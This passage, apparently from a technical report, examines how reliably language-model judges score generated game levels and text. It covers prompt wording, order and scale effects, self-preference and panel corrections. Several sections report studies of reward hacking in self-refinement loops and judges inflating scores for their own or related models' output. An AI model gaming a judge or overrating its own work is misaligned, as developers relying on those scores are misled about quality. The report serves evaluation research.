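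Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. But a coarser scale may also hide a real change, since a judge can become less confident and still answer yes.

The software around the judge also affects its verdicts. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the summaries inside an agent program that sent them in batches of 50, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording the prompt also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because the extra noise hid part of it.

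These results do not cover OpenAI's judges, and the researchers turned off visible reasoning where they could. No one independent has confirmed that the paired instructions mean the same thing, although all twenty are public. The judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best judge matched the human rating on 45.2% of summaries, while answering "4" every time would have matched 34.8%.

### Two smaller sets of judges

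Yagubyan also tested two prompts, one addressed to "an impartial judge" and the other to "a fair and unbiased evaluator". GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared answers to ten of the questions, twenty times with each prompt. The most common verdict changed with the prompt on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini, or 5 of 20 cases.

That 25% is a very rough figure. The true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47% even if the 20 cases were independent, and they weren't, because both judges saw the same ten questions. Some of the five changes may also be noise. If a judge picks one answer 55% of the time, two batches of twenty trials with the same prompt will produce different winners about 44% of the time, with ties settled by coin toss. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

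*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) used five wordings per task and found larger effects. With an identical prompt and almost no randomness, its five judges, which included GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 across repeated runs. Across the five wordings, the average kappa was 0.40 according to the main results table, or 0.24 according to the text. Raising the temperature to 0.7 without changing the prompt lowered kappa about as much, to 0.39. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

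The judges were most stable when checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and much less stable when rating overall quality from 1 to 10 (0.28). But some of the paraphrases may have changed the question. One pair of prompts equates being understandable with being "clear and easy to comprehend", but a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Human annotators also saw some differences, rating the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

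### Rewording that changes the standard

A judge should respond to a change in the standard it is given. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges decided whether an AI agent's behaviour was safe, first under strict rules and then under lenient ones. The share of verdicts that reversed ranged from 32% for Claude Haiku to 70.5% for DeepSeek V3.2. At least 99% of those reversals were from "unsafe" to "safe", the correct direction under more lenient rules.

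The word "strict" may have little effect by itself. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested a harsh prompt for marking computer-science exams. Calling the marker "harsh" changed the average marking error by less than two points on each of three models. The error rose to between 20 and 26 points when the prompt also included rules to award the lowest defensible mark and to give no partial credit for work that doesn't run. These rules contradicted the marking scheme, which awarded partial credit. A developer who wants a stricter judge of game levels should therefore state what loses marks and check that those criteria fit the rest of the prompt.

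Changing the prompt's wording can also change the judge's standard by accident. Across the 60 judge designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy stayed between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Wording also affects some judges more than others. The revised prompt for DefameLM's posters changed Claude's verdicts far more than GPT-4o's.

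### The case that prompt sensitivity is an artefact

Many earlier reports of prompt sensitivity concern models that answer test questions rather than judge answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring code doesn't recognise, and a new prompt can change the form without changing the answer.

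One study ran seven models on six sets of questions, with twelve prompts for each set. On a multiple-choice science test, scoring by rigid code put the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, between 25% and 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash compared Gemma 2's answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics, code that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so the problem is rigid code rather than code in general.

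Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each set, and for 27% of the questions, at least one prompt still changed whether the model was right. These changes largely cancelled out in the average accuracy.

The same problem can affect tests of judges, because code usually has to extract the judge's verdict from its reply. JudgeSense counted a reply as a disagreement if the code could not read it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave such replies in 22.4% of its attempts at the relevance task, so Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat that result as evidence about wording. But unreadable replies cannot explain the large effect on coherence, where they made up less than 1% of any judge's replies.

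Hua and colleagues reworded the questions to the models, not the instructions to the judge, so their findings do not show that judges are insensitive to the wording of their own prompts. In addition, their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a known correct one, while a judge of a story's coherence has no correct answer to compare against.

### The order of the answers

Swapping the order of two answers is another change that shouldn't affect the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers in 439 pairs and also repeated each original prompt. They measured the order effect as the share of verdicts that changed after the swap minus the share that changed on repetition. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had effects of 37 and 21 percentage points, while none of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude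 Sonnet 5.5, exceeded 6.

Some recent judges still strongly prefer one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one. DeepSeek V4 Flash picked whichever came second for 68 pairs and whichever came first for 38.

The way researchers read the verdict can exaggerate the order effect. To save money, some take it from the first word or symbol of the reply, even if the judge would have begun with an explanation. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 such cases with small open judges. Swapping the order changed the verdict 89.7% of the time when it was read this way, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply.

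A verdict that changes when the order of the pair is swapped also tends to be unreliable. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where the verdict changed, and on 60% to 69% of the others.

### The choice of scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation*, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one rater scores consistently higher than another. Agreement between the average student and the average judge was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

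These differences are small, and the best scale varied with the task, so a developer has little reason to abandon a 0 to 100 scale. But a developer should not change scales partway through a project, because the same judge can score answers differently on each scale. On general chat answers, one judge's scores on the three scales, converted to a common range, had an average agreement with each other of only 0.74, compared with about 0.95 for detecting toxic text, a much more clear-cut task.

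Some of this inconsistency may arise when the model converts its judgment into the requested format. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced activity inside five open models and could read out the judgment separately from the answer format, such as a 1 to 5 rating or a true-or-false label.

### Asking for reasons first

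Many prompts ask the judge to explain itself before giving a score, so that the score can draw on the explanation. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), OLMo 2 32B agreed better with people as a judge when it gave the score first, and it needed only 10 tokens instead of about 150. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, removing it hurt many weaker judges and slightly helped a few of the best.

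The evidence that reasoning improves judging is stronger for models with a built-in reasoning mode. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning raised the average score on a multilingual test of judging from 75.57 to 84.45. Reasoning probably helps most when the judge has something to work out, such as a route through a maze. However, written reasoning made a LitBench story judge less accurate.

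### Testing a 0 to 100 coherence prompt

A developer could test a coherence prompt like Word2World's in the same way, starting with two fair wordings:

- **Prompt A:** "Rate the coherence between this story and this game map from 0 to 100. Consider whether the map's environment fits the setting, whether the characters match and whether the hero's objectives fit the story. Reply with the number only."
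- **Prompt B:** "How well does this game map fit this story? Give a score from 0 to 100 based on the environment, the characters and the hero's objectives. Answer with just a number."

Both prompts use the same three criteria and the same scale, and both should present the story and the map in the same order. Adding "deduct 20 points for each mismatch" or an explanation of what a score of 50 means to only one prompt would change its standard.

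The developer then runs each prompt several times on the same levels. These scores are invented:

| Level | Prompt A, three runs | Average | Prompt B, three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 82, 80, 84 | 82 | 74, 71, 74 | 73 |
| Castle | 64, 66, 62 | 64 | 55, 53, 57 | 55 |
| Cave | 70, 73, 70 | 71 | 75, 78, 75 | 76 |

Switching from Prompt A to Prompt B lowers the scores for the village and the castle by 9 points and raises the cave's by 5, while repeated runs of one prompt never differ by more than 4. A pass mark of 75 would accept the village under Prompt A and reject it under Prompt B. The ranking would have stayed the same if every level had fallen by 9, but because the cave rose, the ranking also depends on the wording.

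A score can reasonably be called stable if it changes very little when the same prompt is repeated, and no more than that when the prompt is reworded. A judge that gives every level an 85 would also meet this definition, so at least one test level should contain a deliberate fault, such as a missing sorceress. That level should score clearly lower under both the original and the reworded prompt.

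## What happens when a model's scores steer its next draft?

A judge's scoring errors mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of levels, but not when a system uses the scores to choose a draft. Keeping the highest-scoring draft favours drafts that the judge has overrated as well as good ones.

In this invented case, a judge scores four drafts of one level:

| Draft | True quality | Judge's error | Score |
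|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −6 | 64 |
| B | 64 | +2 | 66 |
| C | 58 | +14 | 72 |
| D | 62 | −10 | 52 |

The errors add up to zero, so the average score equals the average quality, 63.5. But the system picks draft C, the worst of the four, and reports a score of 72 for a level whose quality is 58.

### Why the gap grows with the number of drafts

Draft C is an unlucky case. Choosing the top score usually does improve quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Suppose that drafts have an average quality of 60 with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that the judge's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 8. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10. Errors make up 64% of the variance in scores (64 out of 100), so on average 64% of the winner's lead is error:

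Expected gap = (error variance / total variance) × (winner's expected lead over the average score)

The expected lead grows with the number of drafts, from about 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four to about 1.77 for the best of 16.

| Drafts | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 63.7 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 77.7 | 66.4 | 11.3 |
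| 64 | 83.4 | 68.4 | 15.0 |

When a model chooses among its own drafts, only errors that differ between drafts, such as a misread door or a preference for ornate prose, affect the choice. A judge that added ten points to everything it wrote would still pick the same draft. That kind of self-preference matters when the drafts compete with another model's work or must reach a fixed pass mark, as in DefameLM's scheme of rewriting a poster until it passes.

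Keeping a revision only when it beats the previous draft does not solve the problem. Suppose every revision makes a level worse by 5 points, and the judge's comparison of old and new has a standard error of 5 points. About 16% of the revisions will still score higher than the draft they replace, by an average of 2.6 points. The system would log each of these as an improvement even though it made the level worse.

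Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect without a model judge. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of questions with known answers, so the only source of error was which questions happened to be in the set. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new rewrites were real improvements, depending on the set-up. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

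A model judge adds errors of its own. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and judge them itself. With one program per problem, the share it accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the unit tests. When it chose its favourite of 16, the gap was 59 points, although the share passing the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A larger judge from the same family, Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 38 points on the same programs. These are small models, and a stronger judge would probably choose better.

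A judge's overall correlation with people can hide this weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but choosing its top answer gave only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing the best answer to one prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave two answers the same score in 67% of comparisons.

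### Two experiments from 2024

The best-known experiments on models revising their own text used models that are now well out of date. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages. Over ten rounds, each model marked the errors in its translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if it gave the revision a better score. Each minor error lowered the score by 1 point and each major error by 5, up to a total of 25. A graduate student marked a sample of 50 Yoruba translations in the same way. The table shows how many points higher the models' scores were than the student's.

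| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's marks did not measurably improve. In one example, the original described four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed "he added" to "he elaborated" and left the mistake in place. The mark GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human mark stayed at −11.

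Xu and colleagues call this growing inflation "self-bias", but the figures don't show that the models favoured their own work. A judge that overrated everyone's translations would produce the same pattern, and keeping only higher-scoring revisions inflates scores by itself. The inflation also appeared without any revision, when Llama 2 7B sampled translations and chose the one it rated best. Relative to an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference version, it overrated its choice by 8.8 points with one sample and 20.9 with 32.

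In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and criticised it, and another copy revised it. Three human annotators rated each version using the same scoring guide. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' ratings, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the annotators' ratings were rising again by the end.

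Each revision replaced the last one regardless of its score, so choosing the highest-scoring draft cannot explain this gap. Pan and colleagues attribute it to the writer and judge sharing a conversation. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the annotators'. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier drafts, but each arrangement had only 23 essays, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gap.

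In both experiments, revision improved the surface of the text. Xu and colleagues found gains in fluency and clarity using an automatic measure, and annotators judged that GPT-3.5's essays kept improving in grammar and punctuation. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar result for literary translation by nine models. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and pulled the text towards the reviser's own style.

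### Tests with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields, and let them revise their answers without feedback. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against about ten rubrics, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Over five attempts, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 29.5% to 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. Revising did little harm to these models' answers, but the models rarely found their own errors.

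*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports a result that looks more favourable to self-scoring. GPT-4.1 wrote short creative pieces after seeing all its earlier attempts and the coherence scores it had given them. Its scores kept rising over many rounds, while those of a version that received written criticism levelled off and then declined. But the same model was both giving the scores and trying to raise them, so the rise alone can't show that the writing improved.

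*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that emerged when training rewarded stories for a high preference score, including dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself and stories of more than 2,000 words with needless epilogues. It notes that lower-scoring stories in the same batch as the long ones were more focused. The system added a penalty for excessive length and later had to add another for stories of more than 2,500 words.

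### CreativeGame's substitutes for a judge

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeGame*, tried to reduce the judge's influence by scoring games mostly on *proxies*, measurable properties that stand in for creativity. Their system, published in April 2026, writes a browser game in up to three drafts and adds up seven signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| The game contains the mechanics (rules of play) that were planned | +0.20 |
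| Its mechanics differ from the previous version's | +0.25 |
| Its mechanics are new compared with an archive of 774 | +0.20 |
| A model's creativity score | +0.15 |
| Runtime score | +0.10 |
| Only its appearance has changed | −0.15 |
| Basic features such as input handling are missing | −0.10 |

The system then multiplies the total score by 0.25 if a "playability sanity" score is below 0.6, and by 0.5 if the game fails a runtime test. The test always scans the code for faults such as unbalanced brackets or a game loop that never starts. If a browser is available, it also opens the game, sends a few inputs and collects any errors. After a failure, a model receives the errors and repairs the game. The system also keeps a memory of past attempts and tends to retrieve ideas that scored well, so the total score affects later drafts.

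Ma and colleagues chose this design because they found that GPT-type judges gave almost anything 7 out of 10. They also feared that a system rewarded based on a judge's opinion would produce games that only sound creative.

The evidence shows that the system can change a game's rules in interesting ways. In its first version of *Plants vs. Zombies*, energy generators block the player's own shots. By the third, the generators store those shots and release them later as a stronger attack, so the player may want to block shots on purpose.

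The evidence doesn't show that the scoring caused such changes. Ma and colleagues did not run a comparison without the proxies or one that used only a judge's score. Of the 71 series of games they generated, only nine have more than one version, and the paper describes four of those nine. The average creativity score was about 7.0 out of 10, the figure they had criticised as a judge's default. They acknowledge that they did not check the scores against human judgment.

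The proxies could also be gamed. Ma and colleagues argue that the runtime gate is safe because it executes the code, but the browser test is optional and the scan that always runs only reads the code. A game that doesn't respond to any key could pass the scan if it contained an input handler. An obscure mechanic can count as new even if it is tedious, and a modest plan is easy to fulfil. Models also write the plans, and the paper does not explain how the system identifies the mechanics in the finished game. If a model identifies them too, its judgment affects the three largest signals.

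Halving the score may not be enough to reject a broken game. Suppose a broken game gets full marks for mechanics and creativity but none for runtime. Its total is (0.65 + 0.15) × 0.5 = 0.40 if it passes the other gate. A working but conventional game might get half marks for fulfilling its plan, 0.2 each for change and novelty, a creativity score of 7 (which the formula converts to 0.57) and full marks for runtime. Its total is about 0.38, so the broken game scores higher. These are risks in the design, and the paper has no test of whether the system exploits them.

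### A named fault or a number

A failed path search can show which objective the player cannot reach and the tiles where the route stops, while a coherence score is only a number. The search is also more accurate if its inputs are correct. Word2World's generator received both results together, so the evidence on whether detail or accuracy matters more comes from other sources.

Some evidence suggests that accurate feedback matters more than detailed feedback. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam and Marquez, 2023) found that GPT-4 produced better plans when an exact external program checked them than when GPT-4 did, and that detailed feedback helped little more than a plain right or wrong. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), models did well without any criticism if they made many guesses and an exact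 checker picked a correct one. Zhou also found that a model trained on its own verdicts accepted 14 points more of its answers but was no more accurate, while training on matches to the right answer raised accuracy by 3 points without inflating the judge's scores.

Other evidence favours detail. Lee and colleagues also gave the models two kinds of help, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate after five attempts depended heavily on which it got:

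| Feedback | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| All the rubrics, without saying which ones it had failed | 75.8% |
| The rubrics it had failed | 94.7% |

The same rubrics determined the pass rate, so part of the gain came from telling the model what it would be graded on. When the models were told about only half of the rubrics, they fixed the faults those rubrics covered but still did poorly on the rest. Likewise, a generator told only about blocked routes may fix them and still leave a character out of the story. In *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026), removing diagnostic feedback reduced performance on a maze task by 28%.

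Feedback from play has worked well for whole games, even when the same model writes and tests the game. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model played each draft through the screen and returned a list of fixes, such as checking what should make a stationary enemy patrol. A separate GPT-5.5 judge then played the finished games, which met 66.8% of its rubrics, compared with 52.2% for a system that built and ran its games but did not play them. Claude and Gemini judges ranked the two systems in the same order. The system that played its drafts also had a memory of earlier tasks, so the list of fixes may not account for the whole difference.

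No published experiment seems to separate the two kinds of feedback for game levels. Earle and colleagues did not test their generator without its feedback from the compiler and the search. A suitable experiment would start with the same maps, allow the same number of revisions and vary only the feedback:

1. No feedback beyond a request to improve the map.
2. Whether the path search succeeded.
3. The objective that the player cannot reach and where the route stops.
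4. A coherence score out of 100.
5. The mismatches that the judge found between map and story, without a score.
6. A coherence score that belongs to a different map.

If the wrong map's score helped as much as the right map's score, the improvement would come from the extra attempts. Comparing the second condition with the third, and the fourth with the fifth, would show how much naming the fault helps. A path search with hand-checked inputs should determine playability, and people who don't know which feedback the generator received should rate coherence. The experiment would need about 200 maps per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in playability from 80% to 90%.

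## Which procedures make the scores more reliable?

The easiest improvement is to use code instead of the judge for anything code can check. In the earlier example of 100 levels, the judge passed 10 of the 12 levels that nobody could finish. A path search with the right rules would have caught all 12 almost instantly, and its results wouldn't depend on a level's style or the wording of a prompt.

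A level that fails the search should fail outright. If the developer averages the two results, a high score for atmosphere can make up for a missing route, which Spec2Game's gate is meant to prevent. The judge then gets only the questions that require reading, such as whether the map suits a story about a siege. Its mistakes are also hardest to notice on these questions, so the remaining remedies all concern them.

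### A judge from another family

With a single generator, an unrelated judge usually costs no more than a related one, and the choice can affect both scores and rankings. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, used three judges, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also among the models tested. *K-Bench* adjusted for Sol's strictness and the other judges' scores for its work, and found that Sol overrated itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. Sol also ranked a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of nine, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth.

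Hiding the models' names did not stop judges from favoring answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked anonymous answers to medical questions and placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than outside judges did. Written criteria made little difference, as judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher with five criteria and 1.26 higher with none.

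Other tests found smaller effects. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were only modestly lenient toward models from their own families, and adjusting for this did not change the models' ranking. Some judges even underrate their own work, so using an outside judge avoids errors in both directions.

A developer comparing models from several companies may not find one judge that is unrelated to all of them. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of judges and drops any judge from the same company as the model it is scoring. This creates a smaller problem, because different models are then scored by different panels. If one of three judges is 10 points stricter than the others, a model from that judge's company is scored only by the other two and gains about 3 points on average. The developer should therefore adjust for each judge's strictness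 before comparing scores.

An unrelated judge can still mistake a locked door for floor, or prefer AI-written stories in general. Extra reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When Pombal and colleagues increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The intervals overlap, so the increase in self-preference may be noise, but there was no sign of a reduction.

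### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. Its panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. On one set of factual questions, the panel's kappa with human annotators was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. But much of that gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

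Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five newer models from different families, using their majority vote. The table shows the self-preference ratio on each judge's own code, first when that judge evaluates it alone and then when the whole panel does.

| Author of the code | Author judging alone | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
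| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell significantly for every author except Qwen. On IFEval, none of the changes was significant.

Self-preference alone cannot explain GPT-5's remaining 4.18. A majority of five needs three votes, so at least two judges from other families must also have passed each of those faulty programs. Either GPT-5's faults are harder to detect or the judges tend to miss the same kinds of fault. The Gemma result at least partly supports the first explanation. The panel missed Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models, probably because Gemma's were more obvious.

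The regression that Pombal and colleagues cite doesn't support their conclusion that panels reduce self-preference mainly by including accurate judges. It predicts the members' average self-preference when each judges alone, not the self-preference of the panel's vote, and that average rises with accuracy.

Shared errors also limit how much a larger panel can help. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ between its errors, k judges are worth

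effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ρ averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. At that correlation, two judges are worth 1.44 votes and three are worth 1.68, and no number of judges could reach 2.6. The ten judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were worth 3.51, and changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

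Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes on language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing one or two members of a panel of the five or seven most accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy and added judges ranked 15th or lower, which helped because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. The gain is small, and a developer would need labelled examples to find such replacements.

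### Rewriting the text to hide its author

If judges favour text that they recognise, disguising it should reduce that bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them fiction. Each judge compared its own answer and explanation with another model's, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

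The table covers pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge | Picked the rival's right answer, original text | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Across all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the most clearly biased judges. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and altered explanations, so the synonyms had not simply made the judge's answers worse.

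A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the rival's explanation in its own style, made the judge favour its own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng think that, without a difference in style, the judge picked the answer it agreed with. Paraphrasing can't correct the belief that led to the judge's original answer. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment in which putting both answers into one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, so the result may depend on the task or on who does the rewriting.

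In the synonym test, Mahbub and Feng replaced words only in the judge's own explanation. Using this method fairly would require replacing words in both explanations, which they did not test.

A program can remove most signs of authorship from a tile level without changing the level, by deleting comments and redrawing every map with the same symbols. It can't do this for stories, because a story's style is part of what the judge should assess.

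### Splitting one verdict into five

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, changed the question put to the judge instead of the text being judged. To measure bias, they paired answers whose scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer in similar pairs by other models. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no significant bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own answers the most.

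One remedy for self-preference has the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins the most categories wins overall. This is meant to make the judge less easily swayed by a familiar style than when it forms a single overall impression. The procedure reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of that came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Bias in the other three must have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

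The method needs only a new prompt, though the longer replies cost more. The judges still spotted clearly better answers about as well. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, by contrast, sometimes slightly increased the bias. It isn't entirely clear which baseline the five choices improved on, because the paper describes it in one place as a single choice between two answers and in another as separate numerical scores.

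Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could recognise the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no self-preference, but it was right on only 51% of these easy pairs, which is about as good as guessing. A developer should therefore test a judge's accuracy as well as its bias.

### Changing the judge itself

*Activation steering* pushes a model's behaviour in one direction by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it runs. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a pattern that would stop Llama 3.1 8B from favouring its own news summaries over GPT-3.5's. Three other models voted on which of Llama's choices were justified.

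Three of the four patterns tested reversed 97% of the judge's undeserved votes for its own summaries, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the deserved ones. Suppose a judge picks its own summary 100 times, 80 of them deservedly. The best of the three patterns would correct 19 mistakes and create 38. It would correct more mistakes than it created only if about a third or more of the judge's votes for itself were undeserved. Fine-tuning the model on examples of good and bad verdicts reversed fewer undeserved votes (49%), but only 11% of the deserved ones.

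In one puzzling row of the results, a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference supposedly reversed all of the deserved votes and none of the undeserved ones, although the judge had no way to tell them apart. The columns may not all measure the same thing, so the other figures call for caution too. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most developers don't have for judges such as GPT and Claude.

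Training a judge on people's choices is more promising for stories. In LitBench, the best of the trained judges agreed with readers 5 percentage points more often than the best untrained one. But the training required tens of thousands of pairs of stories, and the test could not show whether training removes a preference for AI-written text.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

A developer can also leave the judge as it is, measure its mistakes and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The levels that a judge passes include good ones it recognised and bad ones it missed:

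judged rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the example of 100 levels, the judge passed 95% overall, 96.6% of the solvable levels and 83.3% of the unsolvable ones. The corrected rate is (0.95 − 0.833) / (0.966 − 0.833) = 0.88, which matches the solver's result.

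The match is guaranteed there, because the error rates came from the same 100 levels. Normally the developer would estimate them from a small labelled sample and apply them to a larger batch, and then the result can be very unstable. Suppose the judge passes 95% of a large batch, and the labelled sample contains 12 unsolvable levels:

| Unsolvable levels the judge passed | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
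| 9 of 12 | 93% |
| 10 of 12 | 88% |
| 11 of 12 | 68% |

One extra mistake in the sample lowers the estimate by 20 points. The formula divides by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, here about 0.13, so it magnifies any error in the judged rate about 7.5 times. If the gap were zero, the judge would pass good and bad levels equally often, and its pass rate couldn't be used to estimate how many levels are good.

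A better judge needs fewer labels, but still a fair number. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples would give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide for a judge that passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad ones and 30% of the whole batch. They also suggest labelling a few good and bad examples first, then adding more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty.

### Separate error rates for each generator

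The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the batch as on the labelled sample. Self-preference breaks that assumption if the sample comes from another generator. GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failing tests but only 1.9% of those by unrelated models. If GPT-5 and an unrelated rival both succeed 80% of the time, and GPT-5 as judge recognises 95% of either model's successes, it would pass about 84% of its own outputs and 76% of the rival's.

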